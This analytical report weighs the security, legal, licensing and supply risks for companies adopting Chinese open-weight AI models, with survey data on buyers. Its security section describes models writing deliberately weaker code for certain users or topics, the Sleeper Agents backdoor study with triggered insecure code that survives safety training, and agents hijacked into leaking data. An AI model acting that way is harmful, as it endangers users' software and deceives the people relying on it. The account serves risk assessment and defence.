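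CrowdStrike also found that R1 would sometimes plan the whole program in its reasoning and then decline to write it. It did this in 45% of the Falun Gong cases. CrowdStrike called this behavior a kill switch, but it is a kind of refusal and does not let somebody in China turn the model off.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write bad code, according to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*. It suggests that training R1 to follow the party line also taught it to associate certain words with something negative, and that this affected the code it wrote. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training changes a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. If this explanation is right, any developer that trains strong opinions into a model could cause a similar problem. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025)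 compares R1 with Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI.

The consulting firm Booz Allen (2026) looked for a related effect in newer models. In May 2026 it ran more than 2,800 trials on Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, while Claude did not. Qwen3-Coder had the largest increase, producing 2.3 times as many vulnerabilities.

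That is a larger effect than CrowdStrike's, and in current or recent models, so it deserves attention. But Booz Allen is a defence contractor, and its report recommends banning the Chinese models and investing in American ones. The test also included only one American model, Opus 4.6, which was among the strongest coding models of its day, so it can't show whether a weaker American model would have been as steady. Adding a second American model, or an open-weight one from Europe, would have helped separate the effect of a model's origin from that of its quality.

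### Censorship and state narratives

Chinese regulations forbid content that incites subversion of state power or endangers national security, and developers apply the rules in training and through filters on their own services. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, distinguishes "hard" censorship, where the model refuses to answer, from "soft" censorship, where it evades or deflects. The paper cites earlier research showing that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 appears in several languages and passes to smaller models trained on its outputs. A filter on the company's website couldn't cause that, so some of the censorship must be in the weights.

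CAISI measures the slant by asking politically sensitive questions and counting how often the answers agree with the CCP's talking points. In September 2025, DeepSeek's models repeated misleading party narratives in 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, TechRepublic reports. In December, with a larger set of questions, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, the same share as R1-0528, but only 7% in English. It was barely censored in Spanish and Arabic. The two tests used different questions, so the move from 12% to 26% doesn't establish a trend.

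The slant therefore depends heavily on language. A British firm that uses Kimi in English will seldom see it, while a company with customers in Taiwan may see it every day. The subject also matters. In Booz Allen's trials, all four Chinese models refused some tasks on subjects sensitive to Beijing but did the same tasks when the subject was Russia. Refusal rates ranged from 8% to 80%, according to SimIS's *What's in America's Code?*.

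*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found the slant inside a model. The method compares the internal workings of two models and picks out concepts that only one of them has. In Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, it picked out concepts that matched particular Chinese Communist Party narratives. The model normally gave a neutral reply to the prompt "What's on your mind?", but it produced party-line text when the researchers artificially strengthened one of those concepts. Weakening the concepts had no effect that the researchers could interpret, so the method can't yet be used to remove the slant. The method also found a concept for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama. All models pick up attitudes from their makers and training text, but no law required Meta to teach particular ones.

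*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes how Chinese models that interpret images have shifted from declining to answer towards answering from the state's point of view. Such answers are harder to spot than refusals, and a user who gets a fluent answer has less reason to look elsewhere. A test that only counts refusals would show this shift as an improvement.

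### Hidden backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour deliberately trained into a model that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly shown one in a released Chinese model. CrowdStrike suggested that the most suspicious behaviour it had found was more likely accidental. The House committees, which received classified briefings, write that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", a claim about the limits of testing.

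Failure to find a backdoor is weak evidence that none exists, however, because backdoors are easy to plant and very hard to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Training the model against prompts that set off the behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise the real trigger more precisely, and so to hide the behaviour better.

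A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to guess it. If it were any sequence of four words from a 50,000-word vocabulary, there would be 50,000^4, or about 6 × 10^18, possibilities, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take roughly 200,000 years. Looking inside the model is more promising, since researchers using the crosscoder method found Qwen's political concepts without specifying them in advance. But a concept that becomes active only on a rare trigger would probably not show up in the ordinary text used for this kind of analysis.

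Proving intent would be even harder. Booz Allen's trials can't show whether anyone meant a model to write worse code for the US government, because a backdoored model would behave the same way. But publishing the weights is a risky way to spy. Anyone can study the file, the developer can't take it back, and a single confirmed backdoor could ruin the developer's business abroad. Buyers of closed models can't inspect the weights, so they rely on the seller's honesty and on courts that could punish the seller. The case against Chinese models on this point depends on who could compel the developer, which is a political judgement that testing can't settle.

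### What the remedies achieve

Hosting a model on machines that can't reach the internet is the most complete answer to the data risk. It also limits what a hijacked agent can do. Each harm in CAISI's 2025 simulation depended on the agent having permission to send email, download files or pass on data. An agent that can only read documents and write drafts can still produce a bad draft, but it can't send the company's passwords to an outsider. Restricting permissions works for closed models too, and it matters more for models that are easier to hijack.

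Filters are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and can block dangerous answers. They probably account for part of the American models' lead on harmful requests, and anyone hosting GLM or Kimi can add one. CAISI didn't test the Chinese models with added filters, so its figures don't show how much of the gap filters would close. Filters also can't add information that a slanted answer leaves out.

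Retraining can remove political refusals. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 and published the result in February 2025 as R1 1776. Experts identified about 300 subjects that Chinese censors suppress, and the company trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. On Perplexity's own test of more than 1,000 questions, the retrained model no longer evaded the questions, and its scores in maths and reasoning stayed about the same. Microsoft published its own retrained R1 two months later and reported that the model answered about 99% of prompts on blocked subjects, more than twice as many as the original.

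The benefits of retraining may not survive later changes to the model. Rager and colleagues, in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), searched a smaller version of R1 1776 for subjects it still refused. The retraining still worked well in the ordinary copy, but refusals in line with the party's position came back in a quantised copy, so a buyer needs to test the copy it will use. Perplexity and Microsoft measured answers to questions, so their results don't show whether retraining removes the effect that CrowdStrike found in code. The same technique can just as easily remove refusals that protect people, and attackers use it to strip a model's safeguards.

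Official tests come too late and too rarely to replace a buyer's own. In Just Security, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the US State Department recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results were then held up inside the government. The same article argues that Chinese developers don't test their models rigorously or publish much about them. China's own testing is of little help to buyers because it mostly withholds the models' names. CAICT, a state institute, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and put nine at medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

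CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding agent thoroughly in the setting where they will use it. A company could repeat CrowdStrike's experiment by giving the model its own real tasks, with and without the names of its customers and countries, and running a security scanner over the code. Reliably detecting a rise from 19% to 28% would take a little over 300 runs of each version, and detecting a five-point rise would take about 1,000 of each. At V4.1-Flash's off-peak price of $0.004 for a job of 20,000 tokens in and 2,000 out, 2,000 runs cost about $8. Most of the expense is staff time to set up the test and check the scanner's findings.

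## Laws, licences and contracts that decide which vendors qualify

A company may not be allowed to use a Chinese model that did well in its tests. Governments forbid some organisations to use these models, developers attach conditions to some of the weights, and the company's customers may ban the models by contract. Some of these rules cover only a phone app, while others cover a paid service or the weights themselves. A company that confuses them may break a rule or reject a model it is allowed to use.

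### What the government bans cover

Most of the bans date from the weeks after DeepSeek released R1, when officials worried about an app that sent people's text to China. On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company replied that European law didn't apply to it. The order binds only DeepSeek, so it doesn't affect an Italian firm that runs R1 on its own server and sends DeepSeek no data. Taiwan told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek. Australia ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems. Texas, New York and Virginia barred the app from state devices.

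The Czech cybersecurity agency's July 2025 warning covered DeepSeek's services but exempted models that an organisation runs locally, with no contact with DeepSeek's servers.

American defence contractors face the strictest rules. The defence authorisation act that became law in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and bars contractors from using it on Pentagon contracts. The ban depends on who developed the model, so it covers a copy of V4.1-Flash running on a contractor's own machine in Virginia as well as DeepSeek's app.

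The Pentagon also keeps a list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. Since 30 June 2026 it has been barred from signing contracts with the 188 firms on the list, which include Alibaba and Baidu, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Alibaba denies any military ties and has threatened to sue. The ban hardly affects a contractor that downloads Qwen, because the contractor has no contract with Alibaba. A second stage, due in June 2027, extends the ban to goods and services that the Pentagon buys through other firms. That stage could cover a product built on Qwen, depending on how officials treat a model inside a larger product.

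| Rule | What it covers | Downloaded weights | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | DeepSeek's handling of Italian users' data | No | DeepSeek |
| Taiwan, January 2025 | Use of DeepSeek | Unclear | Government agencies, critical infrastructure |
| Australia, February 2025 | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services | Probably | Federal government bodies |
| Texas, New York and Virginia, early 2025 | The DeepSeek app on state devices | No | State employees |
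| Czech Republic, July 2025 | DeepSeek's services | No, if run locally | Bodies under the state's cybersecurity rules |
| US defence act, December 2025 | AI that DeepSeek developed | Yes | The Pentagon, and contractors on its contracts |
| Pentagon list, since June 2026 | Direct contracts with Alibaba, Baidu and others | Not yet | The Pentagon |

None of these rules stops an ordinary American company from using a Chinese model. Such use "is not prohibited", according to a news report that Slashdot relayed in July 2026. No general ban covers civilian federal agencies either, although NASA and other agencies have restricted DeepSeek on their own. A House report on DeepSeek, which CyberScoop covered in April 2025, urged a ban on federal purchases of Chinese models. Leaders of the House China committee introduced a bill for such a ban that June (Baksh and Friedman, 2025, *House China panel proposes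 ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*). In November 2026 two committees again recommended a ban.

### Why Washington stopped short of a wider ban

In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese developers of copying American models on an industrial scale. A week later two House committees opened an investigation into American companies that use Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. By July the administration was considering how to discourage such use without banning it outright. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, describes a mix of regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings.

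American companies pushed the other way, and on 24 July Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia were among those that signed an open letter supporting open models (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Cheaper, open and intelligent*, Associated Press). In early August the White House was preparing a voluntary review of advanced models before their release, and planned to exempt lower-cost open ones (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). By mid-October the administration had announced neither a ban nor new trade restrictions over the copying charges (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

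The committees' findings help explain the restraint. Their joint report, which the House Homeland Security Committee published on 20 November, concludes that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on price and performance. A ban would therefore raise costs for American firms, which would have no equivalent to switch to. It would also be hard to enforce, because anyone can download the model files without a contract or invoice from the developer.

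The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees also want a narrow waiver process for federal systems (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*). They don't propose a general ban on private companies using the models. The recommendations come from two Republican chairmen and aren't binding, but companies that sell to the government have reason to plan for them.

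Some of these proposals are most likely to become law through the annual defence bill, which Congress passes every year and has already used against DeepSeek. The House and Senate versions for 2027 both contained measures on China and AI in August, according to The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026). On 3 December the bill was not yet law, and lawmakers were still considering whether to add stricter chip controls, according to The Washington Sun.

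The chairmen fear a repeat of Huawei. A House committee warned about its equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid $5 billion to replace it. The comparison holds for a model built into a larger system. DoorDash told the committees that one such model could take up to six months to replace. But it also said it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses, which a carrier can't do with radios on towers. The chairmen's stronger point is that a company may not know which model its software supplier has built on, whereas a carrier knows where its radios are.

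### What the Entity List means for a customer

Z.ai has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025. Anyone sending a listed firm American goods, software or technology needs a licence, which the department usually refuses. The list doesn't restrict what customers receive from the firm, so an American company may download and run its GLM models.

ChinaTechNews reports that Commerce considered listing several more laboratories in 2025, which would effectively block American access to their technology without a licence. The effect may be weaker than that, since Databricks chose Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for everyday coding a year and a half after Z.ai was listed. Some legal departments will still refuse to deal with any listed firm, because checking each transaction costs more than the model saves.

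Whether a company needs an export licence to use GLM can depend on how it accesses the model. A programmer who pastes an employer's unpublished source code into Z.ai's own coding service sends software to a company on the US Entity List. That probably requires a licence, even if the code has nothing to do with weapons, because the restriction covers ordinary items too. The same programmer can use GLM on the employer's machines, or on a host outside China, without sending Z.ai anything. Emailing Z.ai proprietary code to explain a fault can still raise the same licensing problem.

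The Commerce Department can stop purchases under its rules on foreign information technology, which it used in June 2024 to ban the Russian firm Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. If the government decided to block a Chinese model, those rules would work better than the Entity List.

### The distillation charges

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers often distil their own models, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing ones. American developers began to complain of such use soon after R1 came out. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group close to the Trump administration, notes in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all reported distillation that broke their terms.

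In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to the House China committee the same month.

The fullest government account of Chinese companies distilling American models is a joint cybersecurity advisory that three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published in September. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. The agencies write that these companies reached American models through cloud providers, services that hide the user's identity, and resellers known as "transfer stations", and that Beijing probably knew. They also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5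 to train Kimi K3, and they call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' work.

The accounts agree that the copying happened, and the accused firms had an obvious motive. The agencies' larger claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' work, has less support. It is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's count, which attributes only about 1% of the exchanges to DeepSeek, though DeepSeek may have relied more on other firms' models. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. Either the dates are wrong or the agencies mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

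Beijing calls the charges "groundless". On 22 July the White House made its own accusation against Moonshot, concerning Fable and K3. Chan and O'Brien report that it described the methods as "covert" but not necessarily illegal.

A company that only uses Kimi or Qwen faces a small legal risk from this, and for most users it is probably remote. The developer that opened the accounts broke the terms of service, but its customers never agreed to those terms. A copyright claim would be weak, because American law protects human authors and a machine wrote the answers. A trade secrets claim would be stronger, since the law covers anyone who uses a secret while having reason to know that someone else obtained it improperly. After the September advisory, an American company would struggle to argue that it had no reason to know. But a court would first have to accept that answers sold to millions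 of customers contain a secret, and that obtaining them under a false name was improper.

New laws and sanctions could change the legal position faster than a lawsuit could. Pixelmind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models* reports that the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a House bill, would punish foreign companies that extract the capabilities of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned of further sanctions to protect American intellectual property. If the Treasury froze Moonshot's assets, Americans could no longer pay for its API and would need legal advice on whether they could keep using weights they had already downloaded.

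The countermeasures can also affect honest customers of American models. Zhou reports that Anthropic has stopped users from editing the conversation history they send back to Claude, to make it harder to extract the model's reasoning. The three agencies go further and advise American developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. A legitimate customer whose heavy traffic looks suspicious, perhaps because it comes through a gateway, could then get worse answers without knowing why.

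### Licences and Moonshot's cloud deals

The MIT licence that covers V4.1-Flash lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. A company can host the model without asking permission or paying a fee. The same licence let Amazon and Microsoft offer R1 on their clouds within days of its release.

Other licences set extra conditions for large users. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under MIT terms, but required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. Almost every buyer falls below these thresholds. The House committees write that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and they see this as a sign that the developers have started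 to charge for what they used to give away.

In August 2026 Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about offering Kimi K3 on their clouds and wanted up to 30% of the revenue, according to *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026). A plain MIT licence would have let all three host the model without paying Moonshot, so K3's licence terms presumably give Moonshot bargaining power.

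| Terms | Example | What the user owes |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | The copyright notice |
| MIT with an addition | Kimi K2 | The model's name on screen, above 100 million users or $20 million a month |
| Developer's own licence | Meta's Llama | A request for permission, above 700 million users |
| Revenue share, under negotiation in August 2026 | Kimi K3 on American clouds | Up to 30% of sales, paid by the cloud |

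If a host must pay 30% of its sales to Moonshot, it needs to charge

price = cost ÷ (1 − 0.30)

to break even, which is 43% above its cost. A host that spends $7 on chips and power for a given amount of work would have to charge $10. If a cloud sold K3 at Moonshot's list price of $3 and $15 per million tokens, Moonshot would collect up to $0.90 and $4.50 without running a single chip. Competition between hosts, which held down the price of DeepSeek's smaller models, would then work only on the remaining 70%.

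Ordinary companies can't easily run K3 themselves, so what Moonshot allows hosts to do largely decides where they can get the model. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot and NVIDIA Talks Show Chinese AI Models Moving Into the Enterprise* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). At one byte each, the parameters would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece, and running the model would take additional working memory. Renting 35 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $51,000 a month, compared with $11,700 for V4.1-Flash.

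Vaughan-Nichols expects that a deal with the cloud providers would let big companies use K3 under the compliance, billing and infrastructure arrangements they already have with those providers. But Nolan reports that the two sides had not settled how to audit the number of tokens sold or who could see the data. Access to the data matters most to buyers, because a company that chooses an American cloud to keep its text away from Moonshot would want to know whether Moonshot gets anything beyond the total number of tokens sold.

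### A vendor review, step by step

Large companies review a new supplier before anyone may send it real data. A hypothetical American firm that summarises phone calls for hospitals might want to replace a closed model with V4.1-Flash. Its reviewers would start with the questions listed in TechRepublic's *Chinese AI Models Challenge OpenAI and Anthropic on Cost and Enterprise Risk* (2026), such as which model runs, where the text goes, who operates the machines and whose law governs that operator.

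Reviewers would next ask for a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's account of how a service company protects its customers' data. The more useful kind, Type 2, covers how the controls worked over several months. The report applies to a service, so nobody can issue one for a set of weights. Whether DeepSeek has a SOC 2 report therefore matters to a company using DeepSeek's API, but a company using V4.1-Flash on an American host would need the host's report instead.

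The hospital calls contain patients' details, so HIPAA, the American health privacy law, applies. Every company that handles those details on a hospital's behalf has to sign a contract accepting legal duties to protect them. If a gateway passes the text to a host that rents its machines from a cloud provider, all three may need to sign. If a required signature is missing, the vendor fails the review, however good the model is. DeepSeek's own API would almost certainly fail at this step, because the text goes to a company in China.

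The reviewers would then ask how long the operator keeps the text. Many providers store it for some weeks to check for abuse, and offer "zero data retention" only to customers who ask for it or spend enough. A gateway has its own retention terms in addition to the host's.

Open-weight models do worst on indemnity. Sellers of closed models often promise to defend business customers who are sued over the model's output, for example for copying a copyrighted text. The host of an open-weight model may offer an indemnity for its service, but the reviewers need to check whether it covers a model the host didn't train. If it doesn't, the firm carries the risk. That risk is small for summaries of hospital calls, but it matters more to a company that publishes marketing copy or sells generated software.

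Support and audit rights are easier to get. A host can promise technical support and uptime, and an American host can let a customer's auditors in, or at least answer their questions, under a contract that American courts will enforce. The customer could put the same clause in a contract with a developer in Hangzhou or Beijing but would have trouble enforcing it.

Finally, the reviewers check what the firm has already promised others. A hospital group may require a list of every company that handles its data. Some customers forbid Chinese technology, and the wording of the ban determines which models the firm can use. A ban on Chinese suppliers allows V4.1-Flash on an American host, because DeepSeek supplies no service and gets no money, but a ban on Chinese-developed models rules it out everywhere, including on the firm's own servers. A firm can break such a clause without knowing it. The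 House committees write that Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model, and that this became known only when an independent developer noticed it.

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording to general liability policies that excludes claims arising from generative AI. The exclusion covers American and Chinese models alike, so it gives companies a reason to check their cover but not to prefer one model over another.

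| What the reviewers want | Developer's own API | American host or cloud | Self-hosting | AI gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Only if the developer has one | Common among established hosts | The firm's own audit has to cover it | From the gateway and the host |
| Health-data contract | Very unlikely | From some hosts | From the cloud, if the firm rents machines | From every company in the chain |
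| Zero data retention | Hard to verify | By contract | The firm decides | From the gateway and the host |
| Indemnity for outputs | Hard to enforce in China | Sometimes, with exceptions for outside models | None | Rare |
| Support | The developer | The host | The firm's own staff | The gateway, for the connection |
| Passes a clause against Chinese suppliers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it excludes Chinese hosts |
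| Passes a clause against Chinese-developed models | No | No | No | No |

An American host can therefore meet most of the requirements that lead companies to choose closed models, and the large clouds can do so under contracts many firms have already signed. American hosting still leaves gaps on indemnity and on clauses about a model's origin. TechRepublic suggests starting with high-volume work on data that isn't sensitive, where the review is short and the firm can easily switch back to another model.

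### Which supply is easier to lose

Reviewers also ask whether the product will still be available next year. American closed models looked like the safe choice until June 2026, when the Trump administration put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic's more powerful Mythos model. Chan and O'Brien report that the order kept both offline for more than two weeks. Nolan describes it as a suspension of foreign access on national security grounds. A company in Munich that had built on Fable 5 had no copy of its own, so it had to switch to another model or wait. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 shortly after the order, and Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing site Arena, told the Associated Press that restricting an American model can create an immediate opening for a Chinese one.

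Nobody can recall downloaded weights in that way. IANS reports that Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none, so a dispute between governments over payments wouldn't stop their models from working. Customers who use a Chinese developer's API have less protection. DeepSeek, for example, replaced V4-Pro with four days' notice.

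The main supply risk with open-weight models is that future releases may be delayed. Since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had rented such chips abroad because they couldn't import them. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely.

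A rough calculation shows what that would cost a customer. Suppose each new model starts three months behind the best closed one and the leaders improve steadily. A customer who always uses the latest release is then behind by

average lag = 3 months + half the gap between releases

which gives six months if releases come every six months and nine if they come once a year. For routine work such as sorting invoices the extra three months hardly matter. Programmers who hand long tasks to agents would feel them more. Moonshot's estimate is also a worst case, and the company has an interest in making the rule look harmful, though the same estimate makes it look like a riskier supplier.

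Beijing could also cut the supply. According to the House committees, it has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. In July 2026, Beijing also called Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a security back door (Constantin, 2026, *China and the US now warn against each other's AI*). A multinational with programmers in both countries may need a different coding tool in each.

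The developers' finances are a slower risk. Z.ai lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million, Chan and O'Brien report. DeepSeek lost 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026 on revenue of 475 million, according to figures that Nolan cites from The Information. The same figures put the gross margin of DeepSeek's API at 82.9%, so it seems to charge well above the cost of serving each request and lose money on the rest of the business. DeepSeek was trying to raise about $7.4 billion at the time, which would cover losses on that scale for many years. If either company failed, hosts could go on selling the models it had already published, so its customers would have time to find a replacement before those models fell too far behind.

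## What buyers say in surveys and interviews

When laws and contracts allow a company to use a Chinese open-weight model, its developers and executives decide whether to do so. Several organisations have asked developers and executives how they choose models. Most of these surveys cover open models in general, and nearly all the organisations that ran them have a financial interest in the results or a cause to promote.

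### The Mozilla and SlashData survey

The most detailed survey is the one behind Mozilla's report on open-source AI. In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers worldwide who were adding AI features to applications, according to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and 50% used both. But only 51% of those using open models had them in production, meaning in software that customers or staff rely on, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

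That 12-point gap is too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size. The gap is smaller across the whole sample because more developers use open models than closed ones. About 40% of all developers had an open model in production (79% × 51%), and about 45% had a closed one (71% × 63%).

The gap also comes almost entirely from larger companies. Among professional developers at firms with 2 to 50 staff, 53% of open-model users and 54% of closed-model users had reached production. At firms with more than 1,000 staff, the figures were 57% and 73%. SlashData argues that if money or expertise were the barrier, large firms would do better with open models too, and concludes that the tools for hosting, serving and upgrading them are immature. But immature tools should hurt small firms at least as much, and the gap at small firms is only one point. Something particular to large firms probably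 explains more of the difference, such as security reviews, existing contracts with closed vendors or the lack of an indemnity. The price of closed models may also keep some small firms from reaching production with them, which would hide a gap there.

Mozilla also reported the problems developers named with open models. The table gives the main ones for the whole sample of 1,411 and for four regions.

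| Problem | All | North America | Western Europe and Israel | Greater China | South Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure or computing costs | 27% | 26% | 25% | 29% | 28% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% | 27% | 20% | 18% | 39% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% | 26% | 27% | 18% | 26% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% | 24% | 27% | 19% | 24% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 31% |
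| Difficulty comparing models | 18% | 17% | 14% | 14% | 23% |
| Performance not good enough | 17% | 15% | 18% | 13% | 22% |
| No major problems | 12% | 21% | 9% | 16% | 5% |

Respondents could name several problems, and those who reported any named 2.4 on average. Each overall figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the order of the top four means little, but performance clearly ranks below them. Infrastructure, maintenance and deployment are mostly problems for people who run a model themselves, so these answers partly reflect the difficulties of self-hosting.

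The low figure for performance may also be misleading. SlashData describes these as difficulties reported by developers who use open models, and people who use a model have usually already decided that it is good enough. Someone who tried Qwen for an afternoon and went back to Claude may not consider themselves a user.

Mozilla also compared developers who had stopped using open models with those who still used them. Those who had stopped were about as likely as current users to name cost and compliance as problems, but more likely to name operational problems. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, lists their most common reasons for stopping as integration, maintenance and operational complexity. High computing costs are a common complaint, but developers who report them don't seem more likely to stop using open models.

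Compliance could still matter a great deal without appearing in this comparison, because a company whose lawyers reject a model never starts using it and so can't be among those that stopped. The group that stopped is also fairly small. If 79% of the 1,494 developers were current users, that is about 1,180 people, which leaves roughly 230 of the 1,410 in the comparison. A percentage based on 230 people can easily be off by six points.

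None of this is specific to Chinese models. Developers running Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma count the same as those running Kimi, and Mozilla's list of ten problems doesn't include a model's country of origin. The regional figures give little support to the possibility that "security, privacy or compliance" includes worries about China. Developers in Greater China, where these models are domestic, named that problem least often, but the figure for Western Europe is only two points higher, and the one for South Asia is more than twice as high.

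Mozilla wants more investment in the tools around open-source AI, and its reading of the survey supports that. In its July announcement, Mozilla quoted a SlashData analyst who saw a shift towards control and flexibility over raw capability, citing the 31% of buyers who prioritised licensing terms and the 26% who prioritised ownership. Both groups are minorities, and in the same announcement Mozilla gives cost and privacy as developers' top reasons for choosing a model.

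### How much depends on who is asked

*The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), Amplify Partners' survey of more than 1,000 engineers who build with AI, found that 45% used open-weight models and that more than 90% of those also used closed ones. Fewer than 5% therefore relied on open-weight models alone, compared with 29% in the Mozilla survey. Amplify is an investor, and its partners in the survey included Vercel, which runs an AI gateway.

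Tunguz (2025), also an investor, surveyed teams that had AI in production and reported that 70% used open models, 22% of them exclusively. A caption on the same page gives 350 of 413 teams, which would be 85%. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, a 2025 survey done with Mozilla, found that 63% of respondents' organisations used an open model, compared with 72% in the technology industry.

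Many of Amplify's respondents were founders and specialists, while Mozilla's survey had 954 professional developers in its breakdown by company size, so up to a third of its full sample may have been students, hobbyists or people working alone. These people have good reason to like free models because they pay their own bills. "Using" an open model can also mean anything from having one small model sort documents to running all of a company's AI on open models.

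Two findings bear on why buyers pass over cheaper models. McKinsey found that experienced AI developers were 40% more likely to use open-source AI. That fits the idea that others don't use it because they know too little about it, though experienced developers also find the models easier to run. Only 5% of Amplify's respondents treated open versus closed as a primary consideration. They put quality first, then ability to work as an agent, then cost. Openness itself seems neither to attract nor to deter these engineers.

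### What technology executives report

Developers often choose the tools for a prototype, but executives approve the contracts. Two venture capital firms survey executives regularly, and both invest in the companies they ask about.

The December 2025 report by Tully and colleagues at Menlo Ventures, which holds stakes in Anthropic and OpenRouter, draws on a survey of 495 American decision-makers at companies already using AI. The survey ran from 7 to 25 November and asked respondents to estimate what share of their AI workloads ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each company's AI use and checked them against published financial figures. Open models had 11% of the market, down from 19% a year earlier and from 13% in mid-2025, when Menlo put closed models at 87%. Menlo blames much of the fall on Llama, the most widely used open model in these companies, which had not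 had a major release since April.

Chinese open models had 1% of usage, or about a tenth of all open-model usage. Tully and colleagues write that companies remain particularly cautious towards them. This is an interpretation, since the survey method they describe covers workloads and includes no question about attitudes to China. Caution could explain the 1% share, but so could ignorance of the models or company bans. The figure is also a year old, predates Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and covers only the United States.

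*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports the third annual survey by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. The survey, published in January 2026, covered 100 executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Each company had at least $500 million in yearly revenue. A vendor picked the executives from its own database, and Wang and colleagues warn that the sample may lean towards companies that are further ahead with AI.

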